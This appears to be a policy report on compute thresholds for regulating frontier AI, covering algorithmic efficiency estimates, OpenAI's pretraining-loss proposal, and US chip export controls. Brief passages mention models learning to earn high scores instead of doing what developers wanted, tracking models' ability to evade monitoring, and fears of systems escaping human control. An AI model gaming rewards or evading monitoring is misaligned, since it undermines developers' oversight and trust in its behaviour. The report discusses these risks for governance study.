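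These numbers matter more in Europe than in the American states. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). On the median forecast, there would be about two models per person at the end of 2026 and between four and five at the end of 2028. In the states, the heaviest duties fall on companies with over $500 million in revenue, and one such company may produce many of the models.

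Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who has often warned about the technology's dangers, was among the experts who supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed itself, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

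Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would match the American states' threshold but delay the growth in the number of covered models by only about two years. Kumar and Manning's median estimates put 81 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028, about as many as they put above 10^25 at the end of 2026.

A threshold set relative to the largest model would avoid this. Kumar and Manning estimate that about 15 new models a year would be within a factor of ten of the largest one yet trained, and they expect that figure to stay fairly steady, so a regulator could plan its staffing around it. But the threshold would rise as the largest model grew, even if the models just below it were as dangerous as before. Developers would also struggle to predict whether their models would exceed the threshold if rivals kept the largest training runs secret.

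### Hooker's objection and the first-filter reply

These thresholds are useful only if compute helps predict how dangerous a model is. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold.

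Hooker's main evidence was that small models kept overtaking large ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. Better data, better training methods and extra compute at inference had made up for the smaller size.

Falcon has 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B but used only about five times as much training compute. Llama-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on about 3.5 trillion, so the 6ND formula gives 7 × 10^23 FLOP for the first and 4 × 10^24 for the second. Falcon still performed worse, which supports Hooker's point that compute is an unreliable guide. But both models were below every threshold in the table, so the example doesn't show that a threshold would have picked out the wrong model.

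Hooker also objected to the specific thresholds, arguing that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale and that the policies gave no reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26. When Hooker was writing, no model in public use met the 2023 order's threshold, even though much smaller models were already producing toxic text and leaking private training data. Loose definitions of FLOP also left loopholes. Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts each year to cover a set percentage of new models, and a risk index that combines several measures.

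Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what thresholds are for. They agreed that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They argued that regulators and developers should therefore use it only to identify models that need a closer look, and should usually choose safeguards based on tests of the model itself. A regulator might impose some precautions on every model above the threshold, they said, but should be able to lift them if they prove unnecessary.

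A first filter has to be cheap and work early. Tests of dangerous capabilities are better guides to risk than FLOP, but they are expensive and can't be run until there is a model to test. The number of users is unknown until release. FLOP estimates are available before training, and a cloud provider can check them. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without some filter, a government would have to demand costly tests of every new model, which would ruin many start-ups and leave the market to the largest companies.

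Events since 2024 have supported Hooker's criticism of the threshold numbers. The EU's threshold dates from 2023, and by April 2026 experts and several governments were calling for a change. The California legislature conceded part of Hooker's argument in its own law, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

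Heim and Koessler's view of how to use thresholds has fared better. When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The duties changed much more than the threshold did. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, while SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed bill as a stricter version of the new law. Newsom evidently accepted compute as a trigger for mild duties despite his doubts about it.

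President Trump's recent executive order on a voluntary scheme for frontier models sets no FLOP figure and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covers, as Crowell & Moring note. The director can base that decision on what a model can do, which is what Hooker wanted. But a developer cannot calculate in advance whether its model will be covered, so the scheme lacks much of the predictability that makes thresholds attractive.

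Nobody yet knows how many dangerous models a compute filter misses. Finding out would mean testing models below the threshold, which the state laws don't require. Illinois only encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models. Without that evidence, the main argument for the filter is that no better one can be applied as early.

### What a count of training compute leaves out

Choosing a better number would not fully solve this problem, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can make a model more capable after pretraining. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise a model's capabilities as much as multiplying its training compute by between 5 and 20. The example model would then perform like one trained with between 1.8 × 10^26 and 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is well above the American threshold, but it would legally remain below that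 threshold.

Counting the extra compute, as the state laws do, only partly closes this gap. Improvements that add 1% to the total barely change the count, however much they increase the model's abilities. The rule makes a difference only when a developer uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning. That has become more realistic since 2024, which is a good reason for the lawmakers to have ignored Heim and Koessler's advice.

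Distillation raises a similar difficulty, because a smaller "student" model trained on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" acquires some of the teacher's abilities with much less compute than the teacher needed. The EU recital counts the compute used to generate the training material but does not mention the compute used to train the teacher.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The governor then negotiated an amendment, which became law in March 2026, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the whole article, and its new definition of a frontier model leaves out distillation.

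Inference compute is the hardest of the three to fit into a threshold, because using more of it requires no further training and so leaves a model's training compute and legal status unchanged. A model can do better on a difficult problem by reasoning for longer, or by making many attempts and choosing the best. The example model has 400 billion parameters, so at the background section's figure of 2N operations for a forward pass, it needs 8 × 10^11 FLOP to produce one token. An ordinary answer of 500 tokens takes 4 × 10^14 FLOP. A hundred attempts at a hard problem, each 100,000 tokens long, take 8 × 10^18 FLOP, or 20,000 times as much.

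The person asking does need chips, however. Those hundred attempts would take one H100, running at 40% of its top speed, about five and a half hours. With the same model, someone with ten such chips could handle about 43 problems a day, while someone with the 16,384 that Meta used for its Llama model could handle about 70,000.

So the trend that weakens training thresholds makes it more important who holds the chips. Biden's order accounted for this by requiring companies to report not only large training runs but also any computing cluster able to perform 10^20 operations per second (roughly 100,000 H100s), whether or not it was training anything. At 40% of capacity, a cluster that size could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a month. The rule ended with the order, and the state laws have nothing like it. Export controls, including their rules on foreign customers of data centres,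 now do more to govern who holds chips than any threshold does.

### Rules for models in use

Another response is to regulate inference. In *Beyond Training* (2026), Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, found that the EU Act, Biden's order and Britain's emerging voluntary code all set their thresholds by training compute and attach no obligation to inference. Ansari concludes that thresholds are still useful for initial screening but cannot govern what happens to a model afterwards.

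The survey leaves out the American state laws. Training compute determines whether these laws apply, but the quarterly summaries they require cover the risks of using models inside the company. The reporting duty therefore extends to inference for models above the training threshold, but still doesn't cover smaller models that rely on heavy inference.

Ansari lists twenty ways to govern AI at the point of use and sorts them into monitoring, verification and enforcement. One is the familiar identity check on customers, which cloud companies could extend from those who rent chips for training to those who only run models. Another is to look for signs of dangerous intentions in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Ansari rates each on a four-point scale, from technology that a major provider already uses to ideas that exist only in academic papers.

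Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms earned the top rating, which requires only that the underlying technology be in commercial use and doesn't measure how well it would serve a regulator. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms, matching the original rating on five and going one step more pessimistic on the other two. That is reasonable agreement for a small sample, though it checks only whether the scale produces consistent ratings.

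Readiness also depends on who is trying to get around the rules. Ansari considered developers, companies that deploy models, users, and people who modify models, each at three levels of skill. Most of the mechanisms work when the company running the model cooperates and the user is not very capable. None was adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model. Checks by the platform that hosts the model may survive, but a model on someone's own computer has no such platform.

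Inference rules would probably divide people who agree about training thresholds. A training threshold applies to a few companies and a few very large projects. Governing inference means looking at what ordinary customers ask, and Ansari acknowledges that monitoring individual queries affects privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs. Someone who supports a 10^26 threshold because it affects almost no one could reasonably oppose the inference rules that would fix its weaknesses.

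### Regulating the developer instead of the model

"Entity-based regulation" would place duties on companies based on the kind of company they are rather than on a particular model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed it in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. They suggested a company's annual spending on AI research and development as one trigger.

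A threshold based on company spending has clear advantages when capability no longer comes mainly from one big training run. A company that crossed it would have the same duties whether it improved its models by pretraining, reinforcement learning or distillation, or by running them for longer. Regulators would not need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. They could also examine company-wide practices, such as security and the use of AI in the company's own research.

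The $500 million revenue test in the state laws applies only to developers that have a model above 10^26 FLOP. A firm with $10 billion in revenue and a very capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has no duties under these laws. Revenue is also a poor measure of what a developer can build. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has no revenue could train one of the largest models in the world and remain in the lighter tier of duties.

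A spending test would deal with the start-up, but it would be harder to verify than a FLOP threshold, because companies decide for themselves what to record as AI research and an outsider can't check their accounts by counting chips. Neither test would catch a small group that makes a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by modifying someone else's. That gap should worry anyone who expects algorithms to improve quickly. A third option is to select companies by the amount of compute they control, which would cover inference as well as training and keep the regulation tied to something inspectors can count.

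### Support for reporting and support for compute governance

Few AI policies have had support as broad as these reporting laws. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously, the Senate nearly so, and OpenAI, which the law regulates, endorsed it. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) presents the law as setting standards for safety, transparency and accountability. The American Enterprise Institute, which generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" in its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology.

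These are all reasons to want disclosure, and none depends on FLOP. If Illinois replaced its compute threshold with a spending test that covered the same companies, supporters would have little reason to change their minds. OpenAI may also have a motive unrelated to forecasts, since a large company can gain from having similar rules in every state and from accepting a mild law before facing a strict one.

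Developers use a model's training FLOP count to find out whether they must report under New York's law, but they can leave the figure out of their reports. The law does not list it among the required contents of a transparency report, which include the model's release date and the languages it supports. The disclosure statement that large developers must file covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts but not training FLOP, although the state office can ask for more. In the EU, by contrast, a developer notifying the Commission must supply evidence that its model meets the threshold, and its technical documentation must cover the computing resources used in training.

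This affects the claim that people agree on compute governance. Disclosure keeps most of its appeal when the forecast changes, as the joint essay by the two opposed camps suggested. If algorithms improve quickly, more of the models that matter will fall below the FLOP threshold, but a legislature can change the threshold and keep the duties it triggers.

The support does not automatically extend to reporting rules about compute itself, such as registers of large clusters or checks on cloud customers. Unlike a safety framework, these rules would show a government who could train or run powerful AI. They would also give it the information it needs to restrict access to chips later. For that reason, a free-market supporter of SB 53 might object to them, while a supporter of MIRI's Off Switch would want them.

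## How better algorithms weaken compute as a measure

Legislators who want to keep a training-compute threshold up to date must decide whether to raise or lower it. Training runs are growing, so more models cross a fixed threshold each year, and France and Germany want the EU's raised. But better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. A model as dangerous as those legislators had in mind can then end up below the threshold. On researchers' lower estimates of how fast algorithms reduce the compute needed, an occasional amendment would keep a law current, but on the higher ones it could be out of date within about a year.

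### The arithmetic

Suppose that training a model with some capability takes C0 FLOP today, and that algorithmic efficiency improves g-fold a year. After t years, the FLOP needed for the same capability will be

C(t) = C0 / g^t

To find out when this drops below a threshold T, set C(t) equal to T and solve for t:

t = log(C0 / T) / log(g)

If a capability now needs 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, the compute it needs has to fall tenfold before it can also drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The table shows how long that takes at four rates from the studies described below.

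| Efficiency gain per year (g) | Compute needed halves every | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 11 months | 3.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 2.83-fold | 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 1 year | 10^23 |

Smaller training runs are also harder to notice. At 40% of their top speed, about 32,000 H100 chips can perform 10^26 FLOP in three months. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs 3,200 chips for the same time, and a run of 10^23 needs 32, which fit in four servers. Nobody would find four servers from a satellite image or an application for a grid connection.

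The rate of algorithmic progress also affects how long compute governance could last. In the 2023 interview, Heim calculated that a private individual could afford to train GPT-4 after about seven years, assuming that algorithms improve twofold a year. If they improved sixfold a year and hardware prices fell at the same rate as in his calculation, it would take a little over three years.

A government could lower its threshold every year to keep up with better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency improves 2.83-fold a year, a threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 1.25 × 10^25 after two years. But in Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026, about three times as many models exceed 10^25 FLOP as exceed 10^26, and the regulator would have to deal with all of them. If it instead raises the threshold to keep its workload steady, it will miss models with capabilities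 it once thought worth regulating.

### How researchers estimate the rate

The 2.83 figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others, most of them at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. They collected over 200 published evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger models and more data. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months (range 5 to 14). Halving every eight months means a gain of 2^(12/8), or 2.83-fold, a year.

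In the historical data, models with newer methods usually also had more compute, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from each. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that correcting for this could cut the estimated total gain from newer methods about tenfold.

Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model, replaced one improvement at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Their effects also overlapped, so multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving over a typical model from before 2017, while the actual saving was 7.9-fold. Even after adding generous estimates from other research for things they had not tested, such as better training data, they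 could explain a gain of only about 76-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain found by the 2024 study.

They argue that most of the missing gain appears only in large training runs. When they extended their results to 2023 compute budgets, the total gain since 2012 rose to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

The highest estimates come from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who measured capability instead of loss. They used 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. Few models have taken all the same tests, so the researchers gave every model a single capability number and every benchmark a difficulty number, and chose the numbers that best predicted the scores. They then related a model's capability to its training compute, F:

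capability = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gets from extra compute, and b stands for the quality of its methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with ln(F) lower by Δb / k, so the yearly gain in efficiency is

g = e^(Δb / k)

To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta used the same methods to train all the models in a generation. The average estimate of k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which makes g about 6.

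That answer depends heavily on k, and three families are little evidence. Using only the first Llama generation gives a fivefold gain a year, Llama 2 gives fourfold, and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. Statistical uncertainty widens the range to between 1 and 50. If g is 1, better algorithms do not weaken the threshold. If g is 50, the compute needed for the capability in the table's example falls from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in seven months.

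Ho and colleagues also tried a more direct check by looking for later models that matched an earlier one's capability with less compute. The yearly efficiency gains varied from twofold to 400-fold across the capability range, with a median of about tenfold. They call this check "quite unreliable" and trust the sixfold figure more. They illustrate the problem with GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as one month's progress would imply that efficiency improves 5^12-fold a year, or more than 200 million-fold.

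The estimates of 2.1 and 6 could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues studied pretraining up to 2023. Benchmark scores also reflect fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the newer reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although it made the models much more expensive to run. A regulator trying to identify dangerous models should care about capability, so the higher figure is more relevant, though much less certain.

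### Gains that depend on scale

The biggest improvement Gundlach and colleagues studied was the switch from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) to Transformers. An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier tokens. A Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, compares the tokens in a passage directly with one another.

The researchers trained small LSTMs and Transformers and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. So switching from LSTMs to Transformers would help a developer with a small compute budget much less than one with a large budget.

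This happens when the two designs follow scaling laws of different steepness. Above a floor that no model can get under, the loss of each design falls in proportion to C^(−a), where C is compute and a larger exponent a means a faster fall. If the new design has the larger exponent, the compute it saves grows with the size of the training run:

saving = constant × C^(1 − a_old / a_new)

If the exponents were, for illustration, 0.075 for the old design and 0.1 for the new one, the saving would grow as C^0.25, so a developer with 10,000 times as much compute would get ten times the saving.

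The 3,360-fold total is the product of three gains. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352. A better way of dividing compute between model size and training data, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, contributed a factor of 3.7. Both of these gains grow with scale. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms, and on that basis the two that grow with scale make up 88% of the total.

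If this is right, better algorithms weaken compute governance less than the formula suggests. For training runs of 10^16 FLOP, which anyone could afford, the researchers estimate that algorithms may have improved only twentyfold in ten years. Hardware improved more than that over a typical decade. Amateurs would then gain much less from new algorithms than the leading companies do, and a large stock of chips would remain a good sign of who can build advanced AI.

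But this helps regulators much more with amateurs than with companies just below a threshold. With the invented exponents above, a developer training with 10^26 FLOP gets only 1.8 times the saving of one training with 10^25. A medium-sized AI company would get most of the benefit of a new algorithm, and is more likely to produce a dangerous unregulated model than someone with a single chip.

Scale dependence also affects when compute requirements fall. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of Transformers trained with ever more compute would seem to gain 63% in efficiency a year when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with an ordinary Transformer. The apparent progress comes from training with more compute, and it does not let anyone train last year's model with less. The compute needed for a fixed capability might therefore change little for years and then drop suddenly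 when someone invents a successor to the Transformer. A law that lowered the threshold by a set percentage every year would fit that pattern poorly.

This evidence comes from very small models. The largest had 29 million parameters, and the 400-billion-parameter example model in the background section is nearly 14,000 times as big. A slightly different exponent for LSTMs would change the 352-fold figure considerably, and better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether the gains in their study depended on scale. Leaving a threshold unchanged for years because of this extrapolation would be unwise.

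Gundlach and colleagues also point out, in favour of limits on compute, that some improvements look unimpressive until someone tries them in a large training run. A shortage of compute could therefore slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use, which would let a treaty capping training runs hold for longer.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown name the two effects of greater efficiency that Heim described in his interview. The "access effect" lets more people train a model with a given capability, and the "performance effect" lets every developer, including the leaders, train a better model on the same budget.

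Suppose a leading company can use 10^26 FLOP for a training run and a start-up can use 10^24. If efficiency improves 2.83-fold a year, the start-up will be able to match the company's present model in about four and a half years. By then the company, with the same amount of compute, will be able to train a model that would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods. It will still have a hundredfold advantage, and the advantage will have grown if efficiency gains are larger for larger training runs.

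As algorithms improve, compute can remain a good guide to who is at the frontier but become a bad guide to who has a particular dangerous ability. Which of these matters more depends on the danger. Someone who fears that the most advanced systems will escape human control wants to watch the frontier, and can keep supporting compute thresholds even if algorithms improve quickly. But anyone worried that a terrorist will use AI to design a pathogen needs to know how many people have a model good enough for that, even if it is well behind the frontier.

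Pilz, Heim and Brown recommend using the delay between the two effects. Because the largest developers will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, governments can require them to test for and report those capabilities, and then prepare defences before the capabilities spread. Faster efficiency gains leave less time to prepare. If efficiency improves 2.83-fold a year, the start-up is nearly four and a half years behind, compared with about two and a half years if it improves sixfold.

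### OpenAI's loss data

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures that might mean progress has sped up. The figures are the pretraining losses of its base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages of training. The loss, also called "log-perplexity", is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next in the test text.

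GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A more recent model, with a loss of about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for 13 models. The lines meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to the middle of OpenAI's next range would take a little over three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one.

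The figures do not include the compute used for each model, so they can't directly show how much more efficient the algorithms have become. A lower loss can come from better methods or from using more compute with the same ones. The steeper line is still surprising given scaling laws, because each tenfold increase in compute should reduce the loss by less than the one before.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong forum user gw offers a less dramatic explanation. Many in the industry knew that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. It could then apply all the improvements from that time at once to the larger supply of chips it had built up. gw does not claim this definitely happened, but thinks anyone proposing another explanation should have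 to show that it fits better.

The data are consistent with that account. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. If OpenAI had improved its pretraining steadily, a line through the whole period would have been steeper before 2026 and less steep afterwards.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* reports that capability scores for OpenAI's models began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that scores for Anthropic's models showed the same one-time acceleration in late 2025. A sudden acceleration at one company may therefore mean that it has adopted a method its rivals already had, in which case the industry's rate of progress has not changed.

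Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of capability show no break to match the downward break in OpenAI's loss. As an explanation, researchers at METR suggest that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens. Pretraining loss measures only the prediction of single tokens, so it would miss such differences.

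The test could have exaggerated the break, because OpenAI measured loss on its own code and newer models train on more code than older ones did. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern, but Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that open-weight models gave much the same results whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture of other material.

OpenAI's models clearly got better at prediction in 2026, and much faster than before. But the loss data do not support the claim that a company with a fixed amount of compute can now do seven times as much as one would expect from history. Estimating the gain in efficiency would require the training compute of each model and a similar record from other companies.

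Future progress could be faster than any historical estimate. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. In that case g would rise, and the erosion formula, which assumes a constant rate, would overestimate how long a threshold will last.

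### Limiting loss instead of compute

OpenAI published its figures to support Pachocki's proposal, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), that AI companies use pretraining loss to compare their models and as a basis for shared safety standards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, summarises the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that companies would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. Kaplan also published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply.

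Better pretraining algorithms weaken a limit on compute but not a limit on loss. Suppose governments cap training runs at 10^26 FLOP and efficiency improves sixfold in a year. A developer could then stay under the cap with a model that would have taken 6 × 10^26 FLOP the year before. Under a loss limit, the developer would have to stop at the same level of predictive ability, however little compute it had used. The online commentator Tenobrus, whom Mowshowitz quotes, considers loss "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

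A developer can also measure loss throughout pretraining and stop before the loss reaches the limit. Capability tests of the finished model come later. But a FLOP estimate is available before training begins.

The main problem is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The table gives examples from Anthropic's reply, as reported in oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The capability scores come from an index Anthropic uses.

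| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, largely because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, meaning it predicts text better, but it is less capable. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Anthropic found the same pattern in its own models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

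A loss limit would slow overall progress by an uncertain amount. Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate how fast capability rose among models with the same loss. Capability rose 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models. That is 52% as fast, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, a loss limit would at most halve the speed of progress.

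Ivanov doubts that the result carries over to closed models, especially once a limit is in force. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and researchers into everything else, so capability at a fixed loss might rise faster than it did when nobody was trying to get around a limit. Halving the pace of progress could still be worthwhile for someone who wants more time for safety research.

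Kaplan replies that the same incentive is a danger. A limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Lorica notes has alignment problems of its own. A model trained this way can learn to earn high scores instead of doing what its developers wanted, so a limit meant to improve safety could encourage riskier training. Companies could also find better pretraining methods while the limit was in force, and then make a large jump when it ended.

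Companies could also manipulate the measurement. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives every Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could be extremely capable in every other respect. A real company would choose something subtler, such as changing its training data or the test format. Even honest companies cannot currently compare their figures directly, because each measures loss on its own code. According to oaoage, only the slopes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves are comparable. Differences in how models divide text into tokens add to the problem, which Mowshowitz thinks makes loss hard to regulate.

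Anthropic therefore wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and it plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Tracking all three together would catch a model like o3, but none is as simple to measure as loss, and companies would have more to argue about if a limit were based on several measures. Both companies want a shared way to decide when to slow down, but they agree less on what the limit should be.

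### What a loss limit would still need from compute

If every leading company voluntarily adopted a loss limit and kept its promise, the proposal could work without compute governance, because no government would have to count chips or FLOP. It would also differ from the policies described so far in this report, since the companies would choose and enforce their own limits.

But a company might refuse to join, or might cheat. An outsider cannot work out a model's loss by looking at a data centre. Inspectors would need access to the model and to a set of test documents that the company had not trained on, and they would first have to know that the model existed. Chips are physical, so a government could use records of who owns large clusters, or a cloud provider's knowledge of its customers, to identify where a frontier training run might be taking place. Cutting off the chips would be one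 way to stop it.

Compute would then play a smaller role than it does in current law. Regulators would use a FLOP threshold to identify developers worth inspecting, and loss and capability tests to decide whether those developers had to stop. Heim and Koessler already recommended using thresholds as this kind of first filter, and faster algorithmic progress makes their advice more important. It also makes the threshold harder to set. If it stays at 10^26 FLOP while algorithms become six times more efficient each year, then in two years a company could stay just below it while training a model that would take 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP today.

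## Export controls on chips and remote access

A government can enforce a training-compute threshold only on developers it can reach. The United States cannot make a company in Beijing file a safety report, but it can restrict the company's access to chips. Export controls are the most forceful compute measure now in use, and their value depends heavily on how soon powerful AI arrives. Holding a rival back for two years could be decisive if powerful AI is two years away, but might achieve very little if it is twenty years away.

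### How a chip comes to need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence. It sorts AI chips largely by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. Chips are faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the length makes the speeds comparable. The highest result is the chip's TPP. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so the two results are almost the same:

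989 × 16 = 15,824

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The strictest category starts at a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. TPP doesn't measure memory, however. Nvidia's H200 calculates at the same speed as the H100 and so has the same TPP, but its memory holds more data and moves it faster, which makes the H200 better at running large models.

Whether a sale needs a licence also depends on the destination, the end user and the end use. An H100 going to Shanghai needs a licence because of the destination. An H100 going to a Chinese company's Paris subsidiary needs one because of the end user, since the controls apply to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Until recently, the end-use controls did not require a licence for a chip that the buyer would rent out to a Chinese customer.

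A licence requirement is different from a ban. The bureau can presume refusal or judge applications case by case, and by switching between these policies it can open or close a market without reclassifying any chips.

### From October 2022 to the H200 licences

The United States used to agree with other countries on its lists of sensitive goods, and it updated them when a threat or a technology changed. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a shift that began in October 2022, when the Biden administration acted alone to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Another CSIS paper, *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, describes the first aim of the controls as choking off China's access to the future of AI.

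The 2022 rule covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China fast chips with slower connections. In October 2023 the administration dropped the connection test and used TPP and performance per unit of chip area instead. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, quoted by CNAS (2023), said the difficulty was cutting China off from the best chips without unduly constraining American businesses. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a TPP of just under 2,400 and fell below the new limits.

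The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone much further by requiring licences worldwide. Close allies could have bought chips fairly freely, but most other countries would each have faced a limit of about 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule would also have controlled the parameters of some closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Industry and several US partners protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

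In January 2026 the bureau made it possible again to sell H200s to China. It replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. For any one product, an exporter could ship to China at most half the computing power it shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. President Trump had said the government would take a 25% cut.

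That same month, by contrast, the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for a bill to control remote access to chips (Wise, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The bureau did not count cloud computing as an export, so a Chinese company that could not import an H100 could still rent one in Malaysia. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that Washington was sending mixed signals about what it wanted the controls to achieve.

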